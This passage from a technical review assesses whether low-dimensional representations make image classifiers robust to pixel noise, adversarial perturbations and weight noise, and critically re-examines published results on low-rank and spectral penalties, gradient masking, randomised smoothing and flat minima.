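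*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) uses the smoothness argument to explain why networks trained end to end were less robust than networks trained with a local learning method. It tests the networks with both Gaussian noise and adversarial attacks. In both kinds of network, the eigenspectrum followed one power law for the larger eigenvalues and another for the smaller ones. The smaller eigenvalues fell off more slowly after end-to-end training, and the paper attributes the weaker robustness to this.

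That is evidence that robustness is linked to the tail of the spectrum, which hardly affects the participation ratio. It is weaker evidence that the tail causes the robustness, since changing the training method also changes the weights and the derivative.

### Gaussian noise and the low-rank penalty

The largest benefit in the experiments comes from Sanyal and colleagues, who tested their low-rank penalty on noisy CIFAR-10 images. Each pixel had a fixed probability of receiving Gaussian noise, with a mean of zero and a spread given as 128/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is heavy noise whether the figure is a standard deviation or a variance. None of the networks had trained on noisy images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

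| Network | Clean images | 40% of pixels | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, control | 94.6 | 57.7 | 27.3 | 13.0 | 7.2 |
| ResNet-18, penalty on last hidden layer | 94.9 | 75.1 | 33.0 | 15.2 | 11.0 |
| ResNet-18, penalty on two layers | 94.5 | 74.1 | 35.5 | 16.4 | 11.5 |
| ResNet-50, control | 95.4 | 69.7 | 26.1 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| ResNet-50, penalty on last hidden layer | 95.4 | 75.1 | 34.2 | 15.8 | 13.0 |

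With noise on 40% of pixels, the penalty on the last hidden layer raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points in the ResNet-18 and 5.4 in the ResNet-50. Differences in clean accuracy cannot explain these gains, because it is almost equal within each architecture. With noise on every pixel, all the networks scored close to 10%, which a network would get by always giving the same answer.

With noise on 60% of pixels, the gain from the same penalty was smaller in the ResNet-18, at 5.7 points, but larger in the ResNet-50, at 8.1. A straight line between each control's scores at 40% and 60% suggests that, with noise on about 56% of pixels, each control would match its penalised counterpart's score at 60%. By this estimate, the penalty compensated for noise on only about an extra 4% of pixels. The table gives one value for each setting, with no range over training runs, so it is hard to know how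 much of the difference between the two architectures is due to chance.

Comparing the two penalised ResNet-18s suggests that lower dimensionality was not the main reason for the gains. The control's last hidden layer already had an effective rank of about 10, so a penalty there could lower it only a little, but that penalty came with a gain of 17.4 points. Adding a second penalty, on the layer with 16,384 activations, lowered dimensionality far more there, but accuracy fell by 1 point at 40% noise and rose by only 2.5 points at 60%.

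Sanyal and colleagues suggest that the penalised networks cancel irrelevant directions and so stop noise from spreading to the output. They support this with a quantity called the layer cushion, which Arora and colleagues introduced in 2018. For a layer with weight matrix *W* and incoming activations *a*, the ratio behind it is

μ = |Wa| / (‖W‖ |a|)

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The ratio is large when the clean signal lies along the directions that the layer amplifies most.

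Its connection with noise takes three steps:

1. If noise of total energy *E* is spread evenly over the *n* inputs of the layer, its expected energy after the layer is ‖W‖²E/n.
2. The energy of the signal after the layer is μ²‖W‖²|a|².
3. Dividing the second by the first shows that the layer multiplies the ratio of signal energy to noise energy by nμ².

A rotation of 512 inputs has μ² = 1/512, so it leaves the ratio of signal to noise unchanged. A projection onto ten directions that contain the signal has μ² = 1/10 and improves that ratio by a factor of 51. The cushion μ therefore shows whether the weights act roughly like the projection assumed in the argument for low dimensionality.

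In most of the layers that Sanyal and colleagues examined, the penalised networks had larger cushions than the control, and the control had larger cushions than an untrained network. At the end of the third block, only the network with a penalty at that position had a clearly larger cushion. This is good evidence that the penalty changes how the weights act on unused directions as well as how the clean activations spread. Rescaling the weights or the activations does not affect the cushion, so the larger cushions are not simply a result of the penalty's norm term.

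But the larger cushion in the third block came with almost no further gain in accuracy under noise. One possible reason is that the calculation requires evenly spread noise, and image noise is no longer evenly spread when it reaches that block. Measuring directly how much pixel noise moves each layer's activations would be more informative.

### Three kinds of noise in topographic networks

Truong and Hasson added white noise, pink noise and salt-and-pepper noise to test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, at five strengths each. White noise has equal power at all spatial frequencies. Pink noise has more power at low frequencies, so it changes broad areas of the image more than fine detail. Photographs contain relatively little fine detail, so a larger share of white noise than of pink noise falls in input directions along which clean photographs vary little.

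On MNIST, networks with the weight-similarity penalty were more robust than those with the activation-similarity penalty at most noise levels and penalty strengths. On CIFAR-10, they were more robust only under heavy noise, and the two groups were otherwise about equal. Salt-and-pepper noise produced the largest gap between the two penalties.

The comparison with the control is less favourable. Truong and Hasson report that the weight-similarity networks approached or surpassed the control at the strongest penalty, which implies that they generally did worse than the control at weaker penalties. Their abstract lists improved robustness to noise as an advantage over both activation similarity and standard networks. For image noise, the results support the advantage over activation similarity much better than the advantage over standard networks.

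The scoring also favours the strongest penalty, because Truong and Hasson divide each network's accuracy under noise by its accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, weight similarity lowered clean accuracy from 78% to as low as 74%. If the noise were so heavy that both networks guessed at random, the control would score 10/78, or 12.8%, and the network with 74% clean accuracy would score 10/74, or 13.5%. A weight-similarity network can therefore outscore the control without classifying more images correctly.

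Truong and Hasson, citing Sanyal and colleagues, link their networks' robustness to lower-rank representations, but their own comparison gives little support for this. The activation-similarity penalty also lowered the participation ratio below the control's at all but the weakest settings. Yet on MNIST, networks trained with it were generally less robust to image noise than the weight-similarity networks, and those matched the control only at the strongest penalty. Measuring each network's derivative would help show why the two penalties differ.

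### A standard corruption benchmark

CIFAR-10C is a standard test set of CIFAR-10 images damaged by noise, brightness changes, pixelation and other distortions. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether dimensionality on clean images predicts accuracy on damaged ones.

Chou and colleagues trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with two optimisers, four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random starting points. All the networks correctly classified more than 99% of their training images and between 88% and 95% of the clean test images. Chou and colleagues measured dimension in the last hidden layer using the average participation ratio within a class and a second measure that gives more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes.

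Accuracy on clean test images was the best predictor of accuracy on the corrupted images, though it was not always reliable. The geometric patterns differed between types of corruption, and the strong relation with dimensionality that Chou and colleagues had found in another test did not appear here.

In the other test, the networks' hidden layers stayed fixed while a new linear classifier learned new classes of images. Networks with lower dimensionality on CIFAR-10 did worse. Published ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. For 14 architectures, each with two sets of trained weights, Chou and colleagues predicted that the set that scored higher on dimensionality and a related measure would do better on nine other data sets. They were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), whereas choosing the set with higher ImageNet accuracy would have been right in 37%.

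The corruption result does not rule out a benefit from lower dimensionality. Networks with clean accuracies from 88% to 95% differ in many ways, and these differences could hide a modest effect. A stronger test would compare only networks with nearly equal clean accuracy, separately for each type of corruption. The sweep varied only ordinary training settings, so it does not test a penalty like the one from Sanyal and colleagues, which may change how a network treats unused directions. But if low dimensionality on clean images were enough to protect a network against common corruptions, varying weight decay and learning rate should have produced a clearer relation between dimensionality and robustness.

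## Adversarial perturbations

Random noise spreads over all directions of the input, so it does less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same size, which is concentrated in the most harmful direction. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of equal magnitude. If every number changes by the same small amount, up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out. If an adversary matches each change to the sign of its weight, the changes all add up, and the score shifts about 55 times as far (the square root of 3,072).

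### How an attack works, and how it can fail

To find a harmful perturbation, an experimenter computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how changing each pixel would change the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every pixel by the full limit ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

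1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. It is an upper bound on the network's true robustness at the attack's limit on perturbation size, because a better attack might find perturbations that this one missed.

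A direct attack computes perturbations using the gradients of the network under test. A transferred attack computes them on a different network and applies them to the one under test. The direct attack should normally do more harm, since its perturbations are designed for the network under test.

Gradient masking can make a fragile network look robust. It occurs when an attack misses harmful perturbations because the network's gradients are misleading. Multiplying the weights and constant terms of the final layer by 25 can cause this. The predicted label stays the same for every image, so the network is as fragile as before. But if the correct class used to score 5 points above the others, it now scores 125 points above them, and the network gives each wrong class a probability of about e⁻¹²⁵. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero. The gradient of the usual loss is then also zero,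 so PGD never moves the image and finds no adversarial perturbation.

Gradient masking is likely if perturbations computed on another network lower accuracy more than those computed on the network itself, under the same size limit. It is also likely if accuracy barely falls as the limit grows. At a limit of 128/255, an adversary can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing, and an attack that leaves accuracy well above chance has failed.

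### The low-rank penalty under attack

The largest reported gain comes from Sanyal and colleagues, who used PGD on CIFAR-10 networks trained with their low-rank penalty. None of the networks had trained on adversarial images. The transferred perturbations came from networks without the penalty. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 20 steps:

| Network and attack | Limit 8/255 | 10/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
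|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, control, direct | 31.0 | 21.8 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| ResNet-50, penalty on last hidden layer, direct | 78.5 | 78.1 | 77.0 | 76.6 |
| The same network, transferred | 56.8 | 47.5 | 28.0 | 20.6 |
| ResNet-18, control, direct | 26.7 | 16.6 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-18, penalty on last hidden layer, direct | 31.3 | 25.4 | 17.9 | 15.7 |
| The same network, transferred | 60.8 | 51.0 | 31.5 | 23.6 |
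| ResNet-18, penalty on two layers, direct | 37.6 | 33.1 | 25.7 | 23.6 |
| The same network, transferred | 62.5 | 53.4 | 33.5 | 25.8 |

At a limit of 16/255, the penalised ResNet-50 scored 77.0% under direct attack, compared with the control's 7.8%, but only 28.0% under transferred perturbations. The transferred perturbations obey the same limit, so the network's true accuracy at 16/255 cannot be above 28.0%. The direct attack must have missed perturbations that work on at least 49% of the images. Accuracy under direct attack also hardly changed as the limit grew from 8/255 to 20/255. Both results are signs of gradient masking.

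Sanyal and colleagues ran the transferred attack to guard against this risk. They count its results as further evidence for the penalty because 28.0% is still much higher than 7.8%. That comparison is unfair to the control, since the perturbations were designed to fool it and would naturally harm it more. Transferring perturbations from a third network to both networks would be fairer.

The ResNet-18 results are more believable. The direct attack did more harm than the transferred one, as it should, and the penalty on the last hidden layer still raised accuracy from 4.4% to 17.9% at 16/255. Adding a penalty on an earlier layer raised it to 25.7%, which could mean that lowering dimensionality in more layers gives more protection. But on CIFAR-100 with images grouped into 20 broad classes, the second penalty slightly lowered accuracy under the same attack, from 13.1% to 11.8%.

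Even the ResNet-18 shows a sign of masking under another attack, DeepFool, which treats the boundary between classes as flat, steps towards its nearest part, and repeats until the label changes. Sanyal and colleagues measured how large a perturbation had to be, relative to the length of the image, to fool a network on 99% of images. For the ResNet-18 with one penalty, this was 0.17 with direct perturbations but only 0.047 with transferred ones, compared with 0.016 for the control. They report that penalised networks need 4 to 11 times as much perturbation as the control, but the factor for this network is about 3 if we use the smallest perturbation that any of their attacks found.

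Attacks with a fixed number of steps also overstate robustness when they score only the final image. Sanyal and colleagues found that after a penalised network misclassifies an image, continuing the attack can make the network classify it correctly again. An attack that stops at its first success is therefore considerably stronger.

The gain also depends heavily on the labels. At 8/255 and 20 steps, the penalty raised the ResNet-50's accuracy under direct attack by 47.5 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy by 8.8 points with the 20 broad classes and by only 1.8 points with the original 100. A layer that has to separate 100 classes may need most of the dimensions that the penalty would remove. Strong masking may also have occurred only on CIFAR-10. Repeating the tests with a loss that doesn't saturate, many random starting points and much larger limits would help distinguish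 these explanations.

### Bottlenecks and compressed weights

In Sanyal and colleagues' tests, a rank penalty made a ResNet-18 more robust, but a bottleneck layer with the same rank limit did not bring the same gain. An adversary needed about twice as much perturbation to make the penalised network misclassify half the images as it did for either the control or the bottleneck network. Under some attacks, the bottleneck network did worse than the control.

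This result is evidence against the idea that a rank limit alone makes a network robust, but it is weaker evidence about effective dimensionality. The limit in the last hidden layer was 100, while the control's effective rank there was already about 10, so the limit may not have lowered the effective dimensionality at all.

The bottleneck also changed what the network learned. Sanyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, then trained new linear classifiers on their representations. Accuracy on the broad classes was about the same with the bottleneck (76%) as in the control (75.6%). Accuracy on the 100 original classes was 38% with the bottleneck, 48% with the penalty and 52% in the control. The bottleneck network had lost far more of the detail within each broad class than the penalised network, so the two differed in more than how their rank was lowered.

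They also tested methods that act on the weights. The scores below are for ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 under direct attack at 16/255 with 20 steps:

| Method | What it does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 7.8% |
| SNIP | Prunes 70% of the weights | 1.3% |
| Stable rank normalisation | Lowers the stable rank and largest singular value of weight matrices | 21.3% |
| Spectral normalisation | Limits the largest singular value of weight matrices | 22.6% |
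| Low-rank penalty | Draws activations towards a subspace | 77.0% |

SNIP removed most of the network's weights, as many as it could without lowering clean accuracy, but the pruned network was easier to fool with adversarial perturbations than the control. Sparse weights don't necessarily produce low-dimensional activations, so this result is only weak evidence about the effect of dimensionality.

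Sanyal and colleagues conclude that reducing the dimensionality of a network's representations protects it much better than reducing the dimensionality of its weights. That conclusion relies on the 77.0% figure, but the transferred attack shows that the true value is at most 28.0%, so most of the lead over spectral normalisation may not exist. Spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch a disturbance, improved on the control by almost 15 points without aiming for fewer dimensions.

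### How fast a spectrum must fall

Neuroscience offers a more precise argument about adversarial robustness. Stringer and colleagues proved a theorem about smooth codes, which Nassar and colleagues restate as follows. Suppose that the inputs vary along *d* dimensions and that the number of neurons grows without limit. For the code to be continuous and differentiable, its eigenvalues must fall faster than n^(−α), where

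α = 1 + 2/d

The required exponent is 3 for one-dimensional inputs, 2 for two-dimensional inputs and 1.02 for inputs with 100 dimensions. Natural images vary along many dimensions, so their required exponent is close to 1. Stringer and colleagues measured an exponent of about 1 in the visual cortex of mice.

The earlier example of units that respond to an angle θ shows where the formula comes from. For each frequency *k*, let two units compute aₖ cos kθ and aₖ sin kθ, where aₖ is the size of the response.

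1. Each of the two units has variance aₖ²/2, which is also an eigenvalue.
2. A small error δ in the angle moves the pair's activations by a squared distance of aₖ²k²δ².
3. If the eigenvalues fall as n^(−α), then aₖ² falls as k^(−α), and the total squared distance is proportional to the sum of k^(2−α) over all frequencies.
4. This sum is finite only if α is greater than 3, which is 1 + 2/1.

With *d* angles instead of one, about K^d waves have a frequency of at most *K*, so the *n*-th wave has a frequency of about n^(1/d). The terms of the sum are then n^(2/d − α), so the sum is finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d.

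The theorem does not imply that a steep spectrum makes a code robust, since the earlier layer with only cos 50θ and sin 50θ has a steep spectrum but is not robust. The theorem also assumes infinitely many neurons, so the exponent is only a guide for a real network.

### More dimensions and more robustness

Nassar and colleagues tested the idea by training networks towards a 1/n spectrum. For a layer of *N* units, their penalty is

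(β/N) Σ [(λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1)]

where the sum starts at the tenth eigenvalue. The target γₙ is proportional to 1/n and equals the measured eigenvalue at *n* = 10. An eigenvalue at twice its target adds 2 to the sum, and one at half its target adds only 0.25, so the penalty acts more strongly against spectra that fall too slowly. Shrinking all the activations doesn't reduce it, because the eigenvalues and their targets shrink together.

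They first trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units on MNIST, from three random starting points. They tried three penalty strengths and reported the best in the main text. The penalised networks withstood both FGSM and 40-step PGD significantly better than the controls and had a much higher effective dimensionality.

This is the opposite of what the claim about low dimensionality predicts, but the result concerns the tail of the spectrum. Nassar and colleagues counted the components needed for 90% of the variance, and the penalty does not constrain the first nine eigenvalues. The participation ratio depends mostly on those nine, so it may have changed much less.

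Gradient masking could also have affected this result. FGSM and PGD both use the network's own gradients, and the hidden units used a sigmoid function, which is so flat for large positive and negative inputs that it passes back almost no gradient. Testing with perturbations transferred from another network would be a useful check here too.

In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, penalising every hidden layer improved robustness, but penalising only the last one had no effect. In a convolutional network with the same number of hidden layers, penalising only the last one was about as effective as penalising all of them.

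Nassar and colleagues also whitened the middle layer of the fully connected network, rescaling its activations so that they had a variance of 1 in every direction. This gives the layer the highest possible effective dimensionality, and it made the network easier to fool. This is to be expected because whitening amplifies disturbances along low-variance directions. If the activations have a standard deviation of 0.01 along some direction, whitening multiplies any disturbance along it by 100. Adding the penalty to the last layer gave that layer a 1/n tail but did not restore the lost robustness.

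A 1/n spectrum in the last layer is therefore not enough to make a network robust, and it isn't necessary either. Nassar and colleagues trained other networks with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. These networks did not have 1/n spectra, but they resisted adversarial attacks better than the networks with the spectral penalty. With white noise, the gap was smaller, and the convolutional networks with the spectral penalty did better. Sensitivity to the input explains the adversarial results more simply than the shape of the spectrum does.

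Adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images, also works on sensitivity. For a small limit ε on each pixel, it adds approximately

ε × (sum of the absolute gradients for all pixels)

to the loss. This expression contains no term for dimensionality, so whether adversarial training raises or lowers it is a question for measurement.

### Is there a best spectrum in between?

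Robustness may be greatest at an intermediate slope, which would reconcile these results. A network with a flat spectrum would be too sensitive, and one with a very steep spectrum would also be fragile, perhaps because it relies on too few features. This fits Nassar and colleagues' experiments, in which whitening did harm and flattening a steep spectrum to 1/n helped.

This idea fits Sanyal and colleagues' results less well. Their control's spectrum was already steep and the penalty made it steeper, yet the ResNet-18 became harder to fool. The best slope could differ between layers and tasks, but then the idea predicts very little without a rule for finding the best slope in each case. Nassar and colleagues used their penalty only with a target exponent of 1. A direct test would use several exponents, say from 0.5 to 2, and attack every network with both direct and transferred perturbations.

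In networks trained by local learning, steeper spectra seem to accompany greater robustness. Each layer in such a network adjusts its weights using an error computed at that layer instead of one passed back from the output. In *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020) trained networks with eight layers of 200 units on MNIST in this way. They estimated the power-law exponent from the first ten eigenvalues, which held more than 95% of the variance. The exponent was below 1 in the first layer and grew with depth, and the deeper layers kept more of their accuracy under attack.

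As Gaussian noise increased, accuracy and the exponent fell together, and in the first three layers they followed an almost perfect straight line. Under FGSM, the relation was no longer monotonic. The straight lines are only limited evidence that the spectrum affects accuracy, because Jiang and colleagues measured the exponent on the disturbed activations. Strong noise adds variance in every direction, which flattens the spectrum, and it also causes errors, so accuracy and the exponent would fall together even if the spectrum had no effect on accuracy. The comparison between layers is also uncertain, because each layer received a disturbance of the same absolute size at its input, which matters less if the activations entering that layer are larger.

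*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* links a slowly falling tail of the spectrum to weaker robustness. It trains networks one layer at a time, using a loss that combines classification error with a term that keeps the ratio of between-class to within-class distances at a chosen value slightly above 1. Deeper layers had lower spectral entropy, and so fewer effective dimensions, and were also more robust. However, the loss controls the distances between classes directly, and well-separated classes are harder to confuse whatever their spectrum, so the lower dimensionality may not explain the robustness. The main adversarial tests used only single-step FGSM, on networks whose tanh units saturate much as sigmoids do.

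These results conflict with those of Nassar and colleagues, even though both papers used fully connected networks on MNIST. Robustness was associated with faster decay of the spectrum in the local-learning networks, but with slower decay in Nassar and colleagues' one-layer networks. The training methods differ in so many ways that neither comparison isolates the spectrum's effect on robustness.

### Perturbations in directions the data never use

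An adversary can also move an image in directions in which clean images never vary. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that ordinary training leaves networks sensitive in such directions. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units and train only that layer's incoming weights. The argument has three steps:

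1. Training changes a unit's weights only within the subspace that the inputs span, so the part of the weights at right angles to it keeps its random starting value.
2. On clean inputs, that part always multiplies zero, so it has no effect and training has no reason to remove it.
3. A perturbation at right angles to the subspace meets these leftover random weights and changes the output.

Let the input have *D* dimensions, of which ℓ lie outside the data's subspace, and let *k* of the *m* hidden units be active. With standard starting weights, the gradient outside the subspace almost certainly has a length of at least

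√(kℓ / 2mD)

For 784-pixel images that lie in a 32-dimensional subspace, with half the units active, this is about 0.49. If the subspace has 400 dimensions, the value falls to 0.35. Lower-dimensional data therefore make the network easier to attack.

Melamed and colleagues also prove that a single direction outside the subspace can flip the label of any input if enough of the right units are active. The proof requires ℓ to be very large compared with the number of hidden units. With 784 pixels and a 32-dimensional subspace, it applies only to hidden layers of at most three units. They call this a technical limitation, and it does not apply to the result about gradients.

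The theorem concerns the dimensionality of the data, not of the hidden layer. But the leftover weights do not affect a hidden layer's eigenspectrum for clean images, just as the input-null changes did not in the experiments with random noise.

Weight decay shrinks the leftover weights, which lie in directions the data do not use, toward zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight-decay strength of 0.0005, less than 1% of their size remains after 100,000 steps. Weight decay also lowers effective dimensionality, but it does this by acting on the directions the data do use, so one effect does not necessarily cause the other.

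Smaller starting weights have a similar effect. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST images that they had projected onto 32 dimensions. Reducing the first layer's starting weights made the networks harder to fool with unrestricted perturbations and with perturbations outside the subspace, but had almost no effect on their robustness to perturbations within it. Real images lie only approximately in a subspace, so training has some effect on the remaining directions. MNIST, for example, needs 86 components to capture 90% of its variance and 153 to capture 95%.

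### A guarantee from projecting the input

Projecting the input onto the data's subspace removes any perturbation outside it. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, combine this with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common label has probability *p*, and the next most common has probability *q*. No perturbation shorter than

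(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is 0.64. Apart from a small chance of error in estimating the probabilities, the guarantee holds against every possible attack, so gradient masking cannot inflate it.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. If the images lie close to an *r*-dimensional subspace of an *n*-dimensional space, restricting the noise to that subspace reduces the noise's typical length from σ√n to σ√r. The experimenter can then multiply σ by up to √(n/r) without raising the noise's typical length above σ√n for the original σ. Awasthi and colleagues kept 200 principal components for each 1,024-pixel colour channel of CIFAR-10 images, so the factor is about 2.3.

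Smoothing with the projection and earlier smoothing without it could both guarantee correct labels within a radius of 1.0 for at least 35% of test images. At that level of robustness, accuracy on unperturbed images was about 65% with the projection and 50% without it. At very small radii, the earlier method did better because the projection discards some useful detail.

The projection can also help when the limit on perturbations applies to each pixel. Changing *n* pixels by up to ε each can give a perturbation of length ε√n, so a guarantee against perturbations up to length *L* normally covers per-pixel changes only up to *L*/√n. Projecting onto an *r*-dimensional subspace replaces √n with a factor between √r and √n, depending on the subspace. Awasthi and colleagues look for subspaces with a small factor and compute a provable upper bound on it, since computing the exact value is intractable.

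This is strong evidence that low-dimensional structure can make a classifier robust. But the guarantee depends on projecting every input, so it does not apply to networks that merely have low-dimensional activations.

### How merging directions can make a network fragile

Training can also produce fragile networks even when the classes are far apart. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The inputs form clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles. Once the training loss is low enough, the network approaches a solution that classifies new inputs well, but a perturbation much smaller than the distance between clusters can change its answer. A robust network of the same type exists, but training does not find it. This holds for any network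 width.

A simplified example shows how this kind of fragility can arise and how it relates to dimensionality. Suppose there are 100 tight clusters, 50 in each of two classes. Their centres lie at a distance of 100 from the origin, in directions at right angles to one another, so any two centres are about 141 apart.

One network classifies every cluster correctly using a single hidden unit for each class, which adds up the input's overlap with all fifty centres of that class. But an adversary can move an input slightly away from every centre of its own class and slightly towards every centre of the other class. The hidden units add up these small changes, so a perturbation of length just over 10 is enough to change the label.

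Another network has one hidden unit for each cluster, and each unit responds only when the input is more than halfway to its centre. Small overlaps with many centres now have no effect, and the adversary needs a perturbation of about 71. No classifier could do better, because 71 is half the distance between two centres.

The fragile network maps every cluster to one of two points, so its participation ratio is 1. The robust network keeps all 100 clusters apart and has a participation ratio of 99. Here, merging the clusters of each class both lowers the dimensionality and allows the adversary's small changes to add up.

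## Noise in the weights

The average effect of random weight noise on a single layer is easy to calculate because the noise, unlike an adversary's perturbation, is not chosen to target the directions in which the network is most sensitive.

### What the noise does to the next layer

Let *x* be a layer's activations for one input, and let the next layer compute *m* weighted sums of them. Suppose we add an independent random number with mean zero and variance σ² to each weight.

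1. Each sum changes by e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + …, where the eⱼ are the random numbers added to its weights.
2. Because these numbers are independent, the variances of the terms add up. The change has variance σ²(x₁² + x₂² + …), which is σ²|x|².
3. Over all *m* sums, the expected squared change is mσ²|x|².

The damage depends on the length of *x*, not on how many directions the activations span. If the activations average zero, the average of |x|² over all inputs is the sum of the eigenvalues, so the shape of the spectrum makes no difference. Otherwise, the squared length of the mean adds to the damage, although centring removes the mean from every measure of dimensionality.

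For example, suppose a ten-class classifier separates its classes along nine directions, each with variance 1. The layer also has a variance of 9 that is irrelevant to the labels, either all along one direction or spread over ninety. With σ = 0.1 and ten outputs, the values are:

| Irrelevant variance | Total variance | Participation ratio | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 along one direction | 18 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
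| 0.1 along each of ninety | 18 | 32.7 | 1.8 |
| None | 9 | 9 | 0.9 |

Weight noise damages the first two layers equally, although their participation ratios differ by a factor of nine. Removing the irrelevant variance halves the damage in both layers, but raises the participation ratio of one and lowers that of the other.

Whether the damage causes an error depends on the gap between the class scores. Let *u* be the difference between the outgoing weights for the correct class and those for a rival, and let θ be the angle between *u* and *x*. Leaving out constant terms, the gap is |u||x| cos θ, and the noise in it has a standard deviation of √2 σ|x|. Dividing one by the other gives

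gap / noise = |u| cos θ / (√2 σ)

The length of *x* cancels, so shrinking the activations protects the decision only if the outgoing weights grow to maintain the gap. The other way to protect it is to reduce the angle, which a regulariser can do by suppressing irrelevant variation, however many directions that variation occupies.

The case for low dimensionality is stronger when the noise is in a layer's incoming weights. Unlike noise in the image, independent noise in these weights gives identical units independent errors, so averaging ten copies of a unit divides the variance of the error by ten and leaves the signal intact. Low dimensionality helps here if it comes from copying useful units, but not if it comes from silencing them.

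### Weight noise in topographic networks

Truong and Hasson added Gaussian noise of four strengths to the outgoing weights of their topographic layer. These weights form a 10 × 121 matrix that connects the layer to the ten class scores, with one row per class. They compared every pair of rows to make a 10 × 10 table of how similar the classes are, then computed the cosine similarity between the tables before and after adding noise, averaging the results over 100 repeats.

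This class geometry changed least in the weight-similarity networks, particularly those with strong penalties, and most in the control. The order was the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, accuracy fell by 5–10% with weight similarity and by 10–20% with activation similarity. On CIFAR-10, it fell on average twice as much with activation similarity as with weight similarity. The weight-similarity networks lost less accuracy than the control on both data sets. Clean accuracy differed by at most about 2 percentage points, which is too little to explain the MNIST result.

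Dimensionality only partly matches this order. The participation ratio fell faster with weight similarity than with activation similarity and was generally highest in the control. But at the weakest penalty the control had the lower ratio, and Truong and Hasson still rank the control last for class geometry. The match is also doubtful on CIFAR-10, where their 2026 paper did not confirm that the overall ratio fell.

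Truong and Hasson's explanation is that lower-rank representations are more robust, but they did not test this separately. They cite results from Sanyal and colleagues and from Awasthi and colleagues, which concern disturbed inputs, not disturbed weights.

Differences in weight size could also explain the results, because the weight-similarity penalty favours large outgoing weights. If the noise has the same absolute size in every network, doubling the outgoing weights has the same effect on accuracy and class geometry as halving the noise. The activation-similarity penalty doesn't favour large weights, because it uses correlations, which stay the same when activations shrink. Weight similarity would therefore do better than activation similarity whatever their dimensionality, but this doesn't explain why activation similarity beat the control on class geometry.

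Other measurements in the paper give conflicting evidence. Networks trained with the strongest weight-similarity penalty had the smallest gap between the two highest class scores, about 4 on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-10. By the formula above, networks with small gaps should resist noise well only if their activations are short. But Truong and Hasson report that weight similarity came with higher activation variance and with units that were active for more images, which would suggest longer activations. Scaling the noise to each network's weights would remove the uncertainty.

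### Flat minima and compressed representations

At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely alter the loss. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) defines sharpness, *S*, as the sum of the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian. Adding small independent noise of variance σ² to every weight at a minimum raises the training loss by about σ²S/2 on average, so *S* measures how sensitive the loss is to such noise.

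Building on earlier work by Ma and Ying, they prove that flatness also limits sensitivity to the input. The weights *W* of the first layer and the input *x* affect the output only through the product Wx, which leads to the result in three steps:

1. A small change *E* in the weights changes the product by Ex, and a small change δ in the input changes it by Wδ.
2. The later layers treat both changes alike, because they receive only the product.
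3. If small changes in *W* barely affect the output, then neither do small changes in *x*, unless *W* is large or *x* is short.

Write s₁ for the largest singular value of *W*. The inequality is

average sensitivity ≤ s₁ × √(average of 1/|x|²) × √S

where the sensitivity at a training input is the largest singular value of the Jacobian there. If s₁ is 2, every input has length 10 and *S* is 100, the bound is 2. Lowering *S* to 25 halves the bound, but doubling s₁ would cancel the gain.

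The proof requires a squared-error loss, a training loss close to zero, and disturbances small enough for derivatives to describe their effects. It therefore does not cover most classifiers, which are trained with cross-entropy. With that loss, large weights can make a minimum look deceptively flat.

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown call low sensitivity a form of compression. They prove a similar bound for the local volumetric ratio, which measures how much a network shrinks a small volume of input space. Neither quantity measures dimensionality, so they also use local dimensionality, which is the participation ratio of the outputs when small, evenly spread noise is added to one input. They explain that sharpness does not bound local dimensionality. Sharpness limits the sum of the eigenvalues, whereas the participation ratio depends only on their proportions. For example, if two eigenvalues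 of 4 both fall to 1, the network becomes less sensitive but the participation ratio stays at 2. If one falls to 0 and the other stays at 4, the participation ratio drops to 1 but the network remains as sensitive as before in its most sensitive direction.

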